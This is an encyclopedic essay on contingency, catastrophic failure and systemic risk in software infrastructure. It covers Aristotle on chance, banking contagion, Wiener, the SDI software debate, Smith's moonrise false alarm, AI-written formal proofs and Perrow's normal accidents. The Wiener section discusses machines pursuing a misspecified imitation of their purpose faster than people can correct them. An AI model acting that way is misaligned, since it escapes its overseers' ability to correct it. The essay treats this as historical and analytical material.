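# Contingency, catastrophic failure and systemic risk in algorithmic infrastructure

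## What contingency, accident and systemic risk mean

Algorithmic infrastructure is software on which many other activities depend. Examples include the programs that run stock exchanges, cloud services, security software and, more recently, AI models used by thousands of organisations. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that turns an input into an output, such as the rule an exchange uses to pair a buyer's order with a seller's. Infrastructure is whatever other systems need to work at all, as a hospital needs electricity and water. Once hospital admissions, card payments and airline check-in depend on the same few programs, those programs are infrastructure too.

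A catastrophic failure stops or destroys a whole system rather than just part of it. Whether a failure counts as catastrophic therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A server crash is catastrophic for the server, minor for a bank that keeps a spare, and insignificant for the banking system. Philosophers have approached such failures through the ideas of contingency and accident, while economists have used the idea of systemic risk. Both approaches address how an event that need not have happened can make many things fail together.

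### Contingency

Something is contingent if it is possible but not necessary: it could have been otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the standard formal version, which uses "possible worlds", meaning complete ways the world could have been. A necessary proposition is true in all of them, and a contingent one is true in some but not all. Your parents could have failed to meet, so your existence is contingent. (Everyday English also uses "contingency" for an event that one prepares for, as in "contingency plan". The philosophical sense is wider.)

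A contingent event can still have a cause. An engineer may trace an outage to one mistyped line and explain every step that followed, but the outage is still contingent because someone could have typed the line correctly. Contingency is also different from uncertainty. The encyclopedia distinguishes claims about what could have been from remarks about what the evidence rules out, such as "Mary cannot be in London (she would have called me)." Investigators may be certain that an accident happened without thinking that it had to happen.

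The meaning of "could" and "cannot" also depends on what the speaker holds fixed. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour either, but only because no one has built a plane that fast. Similarly, "this system was bound to fail" may be true if one holds fixed the design, the budget and the staff, but false if the owners could have chosen a different design. People who disagree about whether a technology makes accidents inevitable sometimes disagree only about what to hold fixed.

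### Accident, luck and the automatic

Aristotle used the Greek term translated as "accident" in two main ways. In one, an accident is a property that a thing can have or lack while remaining the thing it is. In *Topics*, he gives the examples of being white and of sitting, since the same person can sit now and stand later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of water, which consists of hydrogen and oxygen by its nature but is only accidentally something people brush their teeth with.

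In the other use, an accident is an event. A man in Aristotle's *Metaphysics* digs a hole for a plant and finds treasure. The find is an accident because it follows from digging "neither of necessity nor usually". Another man sets sail for somewhere else and ends up on the island of Aegina because a storm blows him off course or pirates capture him. His arrival has a cause, but the cause has nothing to do with where he was going. Aristotle concludes that an accident has only an indefinite cause.

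Ebert (1998), in *Aristotelian Accidents*, argues against using either passage to explain the other, since the *Metaphysics* sorts out the uses of a Greek word while the *Topics* sets up technical terms. Ebert also doubts that an accidental property must be one that its owner can lose. On Ebert's reading, whiteness is an accident of snow because something else, such as a wall, can be either white or not white. The simpler reading matters for technology, and it defines an accident as a property that a thing could lose and remain what it is.

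The two uses differ in meaning but are connected in practice. Suppose a stock exchange rents its computers from a particular cloud company. That is an accidental property, since the exchange would be the same exchange with another supplier. If a fault at the cloud company then stops trading, the stoppage is an accident in the sense of an event, and it happens only because the exchange uses that supplier.

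Engineers use "accident" to mean an unintended harmful event. Aristotle's sense also includes fortunate events, such as finding treasure, but excludes anything that happens regularly. If a server crashes every time traffic doubles, it may cause accidents in the engineering sense, but Aristotle would not call the crashes themselves accidents.

Aristotle examines chance events more closely in the second book of the *Physics* (in the translation hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare). He first sets aside whatever happens always or for the most part, since nobody attributes such things to chance. Among the rare events that remain, he picks out those that someone might have brought about on purpose. In his example, a man who is collecting subscriptions for a feast goes somewhere for another reason, happens to meet a person who owes him money, and collects it. He would have gone there for that purpose had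 he known. His errand is then an incidental cause of his getting the money, just as a flute player may incidentally be the cause of a house if the builder happens to play the flute. Chance seems so hard to pin down because the possible errands are innumerable (he may have been following somebody, avoiding somebody, or going to see a show).

Johnson, in *Luck in Aristotle's Physics and Ethics*, follows the ancient commentator Simplicius in attributing to Democritus the view that there is no chance here, only ordinary causes. On this view, the digger found the treasure because he intended to plant an olive tree, and there is nothing more to explain. Aristotle accepts that a cause of this kind can always be found. But the intention to plant a tree does not explain why digging should lead to treasure, since it hardly ever does. Modern accident investigators are in much the same position when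 they have a complete chain of causes and still want to call the outcome an accident.

Aristotle then distinguishes two kinds of chance. Luck (*tuche*) belongs only to beings that can deliberate and choose, so a stone, an animal or a small child cannot do anything by luck. The wider class, which includes luck, is the automatic (*to automaton*), often translated as "spontaneity". It also covers animals and lifeless things. A horse wanders off and so escapes harm, though it did not leave in order to be safe. A three-legged stool falls and lands on its feet, ready for someone to sit on. A falling stone hits a man. In each case the result looks like something an agent could have aimed at, but no one did, and the cause was external.

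Readers of Aristotle usually take "the automatic", in its narrow sense, to mean chance in nature rather than in human action. Masi (2024), in *The Distinction between Chance and Fortune. Arist. Phys. II.6*, finds this reading problematic because Aristotle's examples mix natural processes with intentional ones. In one of them, a stool falls as any heavy object does and lands upright, but people made the stool, and only people have a use for it standing up.

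That mixture suits software fairly well. A program does not deliberate as Aristotle's agents do, but it is made to serve somebody's purposes. A faulty update that shuts down hospitals resembles the falling stone because an attacker could have sent it for that purpose, but nobody did. The modern word "automatic" can mislead here, because an automatic door opens by design and nearly every time, whereas Aristotle's automatic events are rare and follow no design. Several theorists of technology have since written about machine accidents, including the philosopher Yuk Hui, who goes back to Aristotle. In *Sketch of an Axiology of Contingency* (2025), Hui takes contingency to mean that "otherwise is also possible".

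### Systemic risk

Aristotle's examples concern a single man, horse or stone. The most developed vocabulary for accidents that affect thousands of organisations together comes from the study of banking.

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in individual parts. The evidence for it is correlated movement among most or all of the parts, as when banks fail in clusters. A commentary in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Notes from the Vault* calls this probably the best definition to date, but criticizes "breakdown" as vague. It is hard to say precisely whether the financial system was at risk of breaking down in 2007 and 2008. The term is just as vague for software. If a cloud company loses a third of its services for six hours, people can reasonably disagree about whether the system broke down.

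In *Systemic Risk* (2008), Schwarcz compares several definitions of the term and finds little agreement among them. They differ on whether the trigger is any event, a modest economic shock or a single default, but they all involve a chain of bad consequences. One definition, which Schwarcz quotes from earlier work by Kaufman, describes "a series of successive losses along a chain" of institutions or markets. In Schwarcz's own working definition, a shock causes a chain of failures, or of large losses at financial institutions, and the chain must also make capital more expensive or harder to get. Schwarcz excludes the ordinary ups and downs of markets, which are called systematic rather than systemic risk.

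For infrastructure, Kaufman and Scott's wording is more useful because it does not mention money or require a chain of failures. If a hundred hospitals lose their records in the same minute, the whole system has broken down, even if no hospital's failure caused another's. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term from finance into technology regulation, where European legislators have given it new legal definitions. They argue that AI and large platforms create shared points of failure that the older financial definitions do not fully capture. For example, if hundreds of applications rely on the same language model, its errors turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation.

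### Cascade and common cause

A whole system can break down by two routes, and the difference between them matters for nearly everything that one might do about it.

In a cascade, each failed part causes others to fail. Kaufman and Scott describe how this happens in banking. Bank A defaults on a payment to Bank B. If the loss is larger than B's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), B defaults on Bank C, and so on. Only Bank A needs to have been exposed to the original problem. The chain stops at the first bank with enough capital to take the loss. Banks that borrow heavily have little capital relative to their size, so they are more likely to fail and pass losses on. Speed makes a cascade worse because a bank cannot build up capital once the losses are already on their way.

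In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at the same time because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. The original fault affects each part directly, so no part needs to harm another. The closest equivalent in banking is what Kaufman and Scott call a common shock. When one bank suffers a loss, depositors and lenders also withdraw their money from banks with similar investments. The parallel is imperfect because this trouble spreads through people's judgement that the banks are similar, and they may be wrong and withdraw from a sound bank. A flaw in shared software can cause failures even if no one notices it.

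Kaufman and Scott think common shocks are more frequent than chain reactions, and their evidence on chains in American banking is fairly strong. Continental Illinois, then the country's seventh-largest bank, failed in 1984, when nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected all its creditors, so nobody saw what would have happened otherwise. But congressional staff calculated that no other bank would have become insolvent if creditors had lost ten cents on the dollar, and only 27 would have if they had lost sixty cents, more than ten times the actual loss.

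But this evidence predates the 2008 crisis and comes from a setting where banks had limited their exposure to one another. The record of the 1930s is less clear. Schwarcz cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of bank failures in the Depression to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that attributes most of them to the banks' own weaknesses.

Real crises can also combine the routes. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to default. The Federal Reserve worried less about the fund's direct creditors than about many firms rushing to close out hundreds of billions of dollars in similar trades at once. A firm selling alone could have done so at little loss, but so many selling together would have driven prices down and made the losses far larger. The Federal Reserve brokered a settlement, so it was never tested whether this would have happened.

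Buffers between the parts, such as more capital, more spare time or a switch that cuts a connection, stop a cascade but do little against a common cause. A backup server protects against a broken disk but not against a bug in the program that both servers run. Protection against a common cause requires parts that differ from each other.

### A hundred firms

A small calculation shows how sharing a component changes the risk. Suppose each of a hundred firms has a computer failure on 1% of days. In one case, every firm has its own system and the failures are independent. In the other, all the firms use the same system, and they all stop when it fails.

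| | Separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms down per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days per year with no firm down | about 134 | about 361 |
| Chance that ten or more are down on a given day | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all hundred are down on a given day | 1 in 10<sup>200</sup> | 1 in 100 |

The average is one failure per day in both cases, because a hundred firms each have a 1% chance of failing, but the distribution around that average differs. With separate systems, at least one firm fails on most days, and hardly ever more than three or four. When the firms share a system, almost every day passes without a failure, but three or four times a year all hundred fail at once.

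If *n* firms each fail with probability *p* on a given day, the average number of daily failures is *np*. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number scatters around that average, is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *ρ* is the correlation between any two firms' failures. With 100 firms and a 1% daily chance of failure, raising *ρ* from 0 to 1 increases the variance from 0.99 to 99 but leaves the average at 1. Someone who tracks only how often each firm fails would therefore see no difference between firms that fail independently and firms that all fail together.

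One can describe the change from many separate systems to one shared system as a concentration of contingency. Each failure could have gone otherwise under either arrangement. But with a hundred separate systems, the overall outcome depends on a hundred such events, which almost never all turn out badly together, while with one shared system a single event determines the outcome for everybody.

Even a little sharing makes a total stoppage likely over time, when it would otherwise be practically impossible. Suppose the hundred firms keep their own systems but share one component that causes only a tenth of each firm's failures. All hundred will then stop together on one day in a thousand, or about once in three years.

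Failures can do more harm when they happen together, even if the average number of failures is the same. If one hospital's computers go down, ambulances can drive to another hospital, but if all hundred hospitals lose their computers at once, ambulances have nowhere else to go, so the hundredth failure does more damage than the first. Similarly, an insurer that can pay one claim a day out of premiums may not survive a hundred claims on one morning. Schwarcz makes the same point about investors, who can protect themselves against unrelated risks by holding many different assets, but not against a risk that moves the whole market.

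The example assumes that the shared system fails as often as the separate ones, though a large supplier may well do better. If the shared system failed on only one day in a thousand, each firm would have a tenth of its former failures and every reason to sign up. But all the firms would stop at once about every three years, which would almost never happen with separate systems. No single firm could prevent this for the others by staying out. Schwarcz sees the same problem in finance, where without regulation no participant has enough reason to limit its own risks for the sake of everyone else. He compares it to a tragedy of the commons, in which herders overuse a shared pasture because each gains from adding one more animal.

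## Early warnings about automation and software, 1960 to 1985

### Wiener on speed and purpose

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, in the 1940s. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on the future of automatic machines, and *Science* published a version of the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener begins by attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. People who believed this concluded that a machine's makers would always control it and could step in whenever they liked.

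Wiener's counterexample was a program that plays checkers (draughts). The simplest kind scores each possible move as a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, with fixed weights, and plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing, works out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and continues with those. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours, such programs could clearly beat the people who had written them. The programmer had chosen the factors but could not foresee the tactics or even the detailed weights.

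Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but he worried about how long it would take. A fast machine can finish its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". In the same way, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react.

An off switch is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the body no longer senses its own position. The operator can also find out months too late. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, its owner may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

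Wiener warns that people who start a machine they cannot correct in time had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrates this with stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and soon afterwards an official from his son's factory brings him that sum as consolation because the machinery has killed his son. Yuk Hui later drew on Wiener for a theory of algorithmic catastrophe. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) traces the origins of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people actually have, to Wiener's warning.

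Wiener's gravest example is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

Wiener's argument depends on all three steps, because surprising behaviour would matter less if people had time to intervene, and speed would matter less if the purpose were right. People must therefore check the purpose in advance, but Wiener offers no method for doing so.

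### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program of the time, rejected Wiener's conclusions about such programs in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main passages of his refutation. "A machine is not a genie", Samuel wrote. He argued that it has no will, does not work by magic, and produces only what people put into it, apart from the occasional malfunction. Its apparent intentions are those of the programmer, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. Anyone who thought otherwise, he said, had to believe either in magic or that the human will was an illusion.

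Samuel is right that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument does not require them to have one. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner without having a will or malfunctioning, so Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover it.

The claim that nothing comes out of a program unless somebody put it in has held up less well, because rules can have consequences that nobody foresaw. A program's output does follow from its instructions and data, but in that sense whoever wrote down the rules of chess also put in every game ever played. A programmer who loses to his own program can hardly be said to have intended its winning moves. The difficulty is clearer with modern AI models, whose developers choose a training procedure that then sets billions of weights.

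Wiener's evidence was also weaker than it looked in 1960. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the checkers program a monumental achievement for its day, but says it never lived up to its billing. The program left people with the false impression that checkers was a solved game. But Wiener's argument required only that the program behave in unforeseen ways, which even a mediocre player can do.

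Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) described the later fears as "largely unjustified", although he conceded that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information. He objected most to "flaying the computer for man's failings". If a machine has no will, he argued, the people who build it and start it are responsible for what it does. This is probably the part of his case that has lasted best. Wiener had said something similar in 1952, in a passage that Samuel quotes with approval, describing the danger of machines as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

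### The missile defence dispute

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", aimed to detect Soviet missiles, tell warheads from decoys and destroy them in flight. Software would have to coordinate all of this. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, sat on the programme's computing panel until he resigned on 28 June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation. Parnas had no general objection to weapons research, but he thought nobody would ever be able to trust this software.

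Software was hard to test partly because digital systems jump between separate states instead of changing continuously. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so an engineer who has tested it at several loads can infer what happens in between. In a digital system, a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output, so a successful test is poor evidence about even the most similar case. Engineers can still test computer chips thoroughly, because chips mostly consist of small circuits repeated many times. Software lacks this repetition and has far too many states to test them all. A program with just 300 independent yes-or-no variables has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

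Programmers usually deal with software errors by testing programs in realistic conditions. Parnas writes that after even a minor change to a military aircraft's software, engineers test it on the ground and then in flight, and errors still turn up in battle. The only realistic test of a missile shield would be a nuclear attack. Its software would also rest on assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of an attack. Wiener had seen the same problem with a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war, and Parnas extended it to any program for fighting one.

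Parnas argues that software becomes reliable only through repairs made in the field, and that a missile attack would be over before anyone could make them. As evidence of such repairs, he describes programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to modify software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

Parnas also considered software designed to keep working when some of its equipment fails. He had seen this succeed only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and statistically independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. When an attacker disables many sensors and weapons together, those failures are not independent, so the design fails to protect the system, just as backup servers do not protect against a bug they all share.

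John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, insisted in his note *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He left the radars and weapons to others. In a letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) accused SDI's critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against it. A December draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), discussed the space programme's computers and acknowledged that the programme too had suffered system failures.

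McCarthy was right that there is no such law, and Parnas had no proof that systems of this sort could not be built, though he said so. But his main conclusion was that nobody would ever have good reason to believe the software worked, because the demands on it were so extreme and no realistic test was possible. Verification could supply that reason only if there were a trustworthy specification to check the program against, and Parnas argued that nobody had the information to write one. The comparison with spaceflight does not help much, since engineers can fly a spacecraft without a crew first and no enemy is trying to defeat it. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, so events did not settle the dispute.

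### The moonrise alarm and the limits of proof

On the day Parnas resigned, a congress of physicians against nuclear war opened in Budapest. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, had written *The Limits of Correctness* for its symposium on unintentional war. Smith (1985) argues that people could not sleep more easily even if computer scientists proved all the programs in nuclear weapons systems correct. His main example is a false alarm from 25 years earlier.

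On 5 October 1960, less than three weeks after Samuel's refutation appeared, the new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The report carried a certainty of 99.9 percent, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). Officers held an emergency conference and decided that an attack was very unlikely, because international tension was not particularly high, the system had only recently gone into service, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up "echoes from the moon", according to the National Security Archive. Smith adds that the first attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

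Smith starts from the fact that every program relies on a simplified model of the world. Some traffic lights, for example, use a model in which vehicles contain a lot of metal, so the detectors under the road often miss bicycles. Using such a model, designers write a specification of what the program should achieve, and programmers write the program, which sets out how to achieve it. A "proof of correctness" establishes that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Smith thinks the name is misleading and prefers "relative consistency", because the proof compares two formal descriptions.

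This leaves room for two kinds of error. In the first, the specification does not express what its author wanted. Smith imagines a program meant to split a number *C* into two factors, *A* and *B*, where the specification is *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. That satisfies the specification, so the proof is sound, but the answer is useless. The specification's author then adds that neither factor may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14.

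In the second, the model omits something in the world that matters. Suppose the designers at Thule had written a formal specification requiring the system to report an attack whenever radar echoes matched the pattern of approaching missiles, and their model did not include the moon. Programmers could write code to do this and prove that it did so for every possible signal. If the rising moon's echoes then matched the pattern, the program would report an attack, as the specification required. A better specification would have excluded the moon, whose position astronomers can calculate years ahead, but somebody would have had to think of the moon first. Neither the proof nor a simulation built from the same model would give anyone a reason to do so.

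The officers who assessed the report avoided the mistake because they had time to discuss it and used information that was not in the model, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts. Smith doubts that people would do better than computers if they had only a few seconds, since people also reason with partial models. He suggests that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down, which would also give the operators Wiener described the time they lack.

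In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), Ladkin objects that Smith treats all models as rough imitations. A scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is an imitation, and engineers may well doubt how closely it matches the real one. But someone who counts five oranges in a bowl gets the number right even though the count leaves out their colour and taste. For a chip that does arithmetic, a proof can cover everything the user wants, provided the hardware works. Ladkin adds that nearly everyone in the field already accepts that a proof cannot guarantee that a program does what the user intended, and says he would certainly sleep better if the programs were proved correct.

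Ladkin's objection narrows Smith's conclusion but does not overturn it. An exchange's rule for pairing buyers with sellers is close to arithmetic, because the exchange itself decides what counts as a correct match. Predicting how traders will behave when prices collapse is more like the wind tunnel example. Harmful errors seem to come mostly from this second, less certain kind of problem. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes on the blog Dijkstra's Cry, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

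### What cheap proof changes

In 1985 proofs also took too much work to matter much in practice. The programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines, while Smith cites an estimate of at least ten million lines for SDI. AI has since removed much of the labour. *Specula* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents produce formal specifications of system software and check designs against them without human help. For *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built specifications, programs and machine-checked proofs for 500 real repair tasks from large software projects. Each proof covers the new or changed code and relies on stated assumptions about the existing functions it uses.

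Such proofs answer Parnas's worry about discrete behaviour fairly directly, because they cover every input that the specification allows, while tests sample only a few. McCarthy's confidence in verification looks more justified now than it did in 1985. Among repairs by the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 that had passed every hidden test, Ma and colleagues found that about a quarter were still wrong for some input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85% to 95%.

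But the model gained nothing when it had to write the specification itself. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the usual fault was Smith's factoring problem, in which a specification constrains part of the required behaviour and leaves the rest open. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set includes 182 flawed program specifications or descriptions, and the code passes verification in every case.

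They also offer a partial remedy, in which one AI model translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. The method's average accuracy on faithful and flawed specifications, with the two groups weighted equally, is 88 to 93%, depending on the formal language, compared with 80 to 84% for a single model that sees both texts at once. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right.

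Consulting the user would not have prevented the moonrise alarm, because the designers had not thought of the moon either, and a program that followed their request perfectly would still have omitted it. When a program's surroundings are other software, researchers can run that software and compare it with the model, as Ma and colleagues do with at least 100,000 generated inputs per task, but they cannot do the same with a nuclear attack or the reactions of thousands of frightened investors.

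Making programs easier to prove correct may also tempt people to rely on one specification in many places. Two suppliers can write different programs and prove both correct against the same specification, and a customer who buys both may think that one is a backup for the other. Having two programs protects against a programming error in either one, but not against an error in the specification. If the specification for a missile-warning system doesn't account for the moon, both programs will raise a false alarm when the moon rises.

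## Normal accident theory and its rivals, from 1984

The radar in Greenland had a single flaw, which its designers could have removed if they had thought of the moon. The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied a different kind of accident, in which several small faults combine in a way nobody foresaw. He began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Perrow wrote a paper on the plant's organisation for the presidential commission that investigated the accident, published his own explanation in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981), and developed it into a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984).

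### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the hot core under high pressure, which kept it from boiling. It passed its heat to the secondary loop, where steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of steam, controlled the pressure in the primary loop.

Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps that fed the secondary loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled some purifying equipment. The turbine shut down within two seconds. Pressure in the primary loop rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. So far the plant had responded as its designers intended, but radioactive decay was still producing about 6% as much heat as the reactor had while running, and that heat had to be removed.

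Emergency pumps started to feed the secondary loop, but a closed valve blocked each of their two lines. Workers had shut both valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. A maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights, and the operator missed the other. Meanwhile the relief valve, which should have closed after 13 seconds, stuck open. Its light in the control room showed only that the power holding it open had gone off, but the operators took this to mean the valve had shut.

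The summary *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) lists four failures: the stopped pumps, the blocked lines, the stuck valve and the misleading light. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

As water escaped through the relief valve at Three Mile Island, the pressure fell until the water around the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The pressurizer's gauge therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. No instrument measured the water in the reactor vessel because, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators took the rising gauge to mean that the whole system was full. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. So when two large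 pumps automatically began to inject emergency water, an operator soon turned one off and slowed the other, reducing their combined flow to less than a tenth.

Each of the other clues had an innocent explanation. A temperature above 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve was supposed to mean that the valve was open, but a small leak had kept that pipe close to 200°F for some time. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. It took two hours and 22 minutes for somebody to close a backup valve and stop the loss of coolant, which Perrow credits to the insight of a person who had just arrived. Over half the core melted, though the NRC puts the average dose to people nearby at about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray and reports no detectable effect on health.

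The case fits the theory a little less neatly than Perrow's summary suggests. The blocked emergency lines confused the operators, but an operator opened them after eight minutes, and they did not significantly affect the damage. The central misunderstanding was not entirely new either. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve in about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the plant was not damaged. The company that built both reactors could have foreseen the Three Mile Island accident, even though the operators could not, but nobody passed the lesson on to the plant in time.

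### Complexity and coupling

Perrow explains such accidents by two properties of the system. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that are unplanned or hard to see. It grows when one component serves several others, when parts sit close together, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another saves fuel, but a fault in either stage can now disturb the other. Perrow contrasts complex systems with linear ones, where each part mainly affects the next in line.

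Tight coupling means there is no slack between parts, so a change in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. The steps must follow a fixed order, none can be delayed, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided.

The two properties vary independently, which gives Perrow's chart four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
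| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When a dam breaks, people understand what is happening but can't stop the water. A fault on an assembly line is also easy to understand, and the workers can halt the line while they fix it. In a university, departments, budgets and timetables affect each other in ways no one fully grasps, but there is time to find another lecturer or reverse a bad decision. The nuclear plant is the only one of the four where operators face a fault that they don't understand and must deal with immediately.

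Perrow's argument for inevitability starts from the fact that design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail. Engineers add safeguards against the failures they can think of, mostly one at a time, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. If 1,000 parts are arranged in a line and each can affect only its neighbours, there are 999 pairs to check. If any part can affect any other, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Even if only one in a million of those groups of three could defeat the safeguards, there would still be about 166 ways to have an accident, and no one could list them beforehand. Sooner or later one of these combinations will occur, and in a tightly coupled system the failure will spread before the operators have worked out what it is.

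"Normal" therefore means that the possibility of such accidents is inherent in the system, not that they are common. As Perrow puts it, in a line quoted in an Ohio University course's *Book Review*, "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." A commentary, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, objects that complexity and coupling are lasting conditions, and a condition alone cannot produce an event. That is correct, but Perrow's argument still holds because the triggering events are small failures, which large plants have all the time.

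### When safeguards add risk

People usually respond to an accident by adding a safeguard, but Perrow argues that each one also adds parts and connections, and so may make new kinds of accident possible. At Chernobyl, the test of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. There were smaller examples at Three Mile Island, where workers had closed both emergency lines to test the emergency pumps, so the second line could not serve as a backup for the first. Perrow also says that one of the four failures there was in a newly installed safety device, apparently the light that misled the operators.

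Safeguards also change how people behave. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. Managers who knew about the spare felt safe enough to launch in cold weather. The failure of the first seal then led to the failure of the second.

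Perrow argues that better management cannot easily solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organisation. A tightly coupled system needs a central authority that can see the whole system and order a fast, uniform response, while a complex one needs people on the spot who can notice something odd and act without asking permission. Perrow doubts that one organisation can do both. He recommends abandoning the systems with the most catastrophic potential, shrinking them, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

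### Organisations that seldom fail

Some organisations seemed to run hazardous technologies for long periods with very few serious failures, which Perrow thought impossible. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* dates research on these high-reliability organisations to the mid-1980s at Berkeley, where Karlene Roberts worked with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. Karl Weick soon joined them. Their main cases were two American aircraft carriers and the US air traffic control system.

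On a carrier, jets land in quick succession on a short moving deck. The navy has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can call off a landing. At least three people control the setting of the gear that catches each aircraft. The researchers concluded that such organisations switch between central and local authority as the situation demands. They also found that staff worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations and defer to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

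This is good evidence that some organisations have solved the dilemma, but weaker evidence that others can copy them. Leveson and colleagues point out that the researchers chose organisations with good records and then described their habits. Nobody had checked whether organisations with poor records had the same habits. The cases were also unusually favourable. Air traffic control had kept much the same technology for 30 years, and the Berkeley team observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with few consequences.

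Even the sailor's authority to call off a landing is a special case, because doing so at sea is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off, and Leveson and colleagues report near misses of this kind. A person on the spot can act safely there only with information about the whole system, or if somebody has already separated the runways.

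### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory, because no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident and the military had discipline, money and strong reasons to be careful. Sagan searched the records for near misses and found many.

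In 1979, missile-warning computers falsely indicated a large Soviet attack. According to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate before the mistake was discovered.

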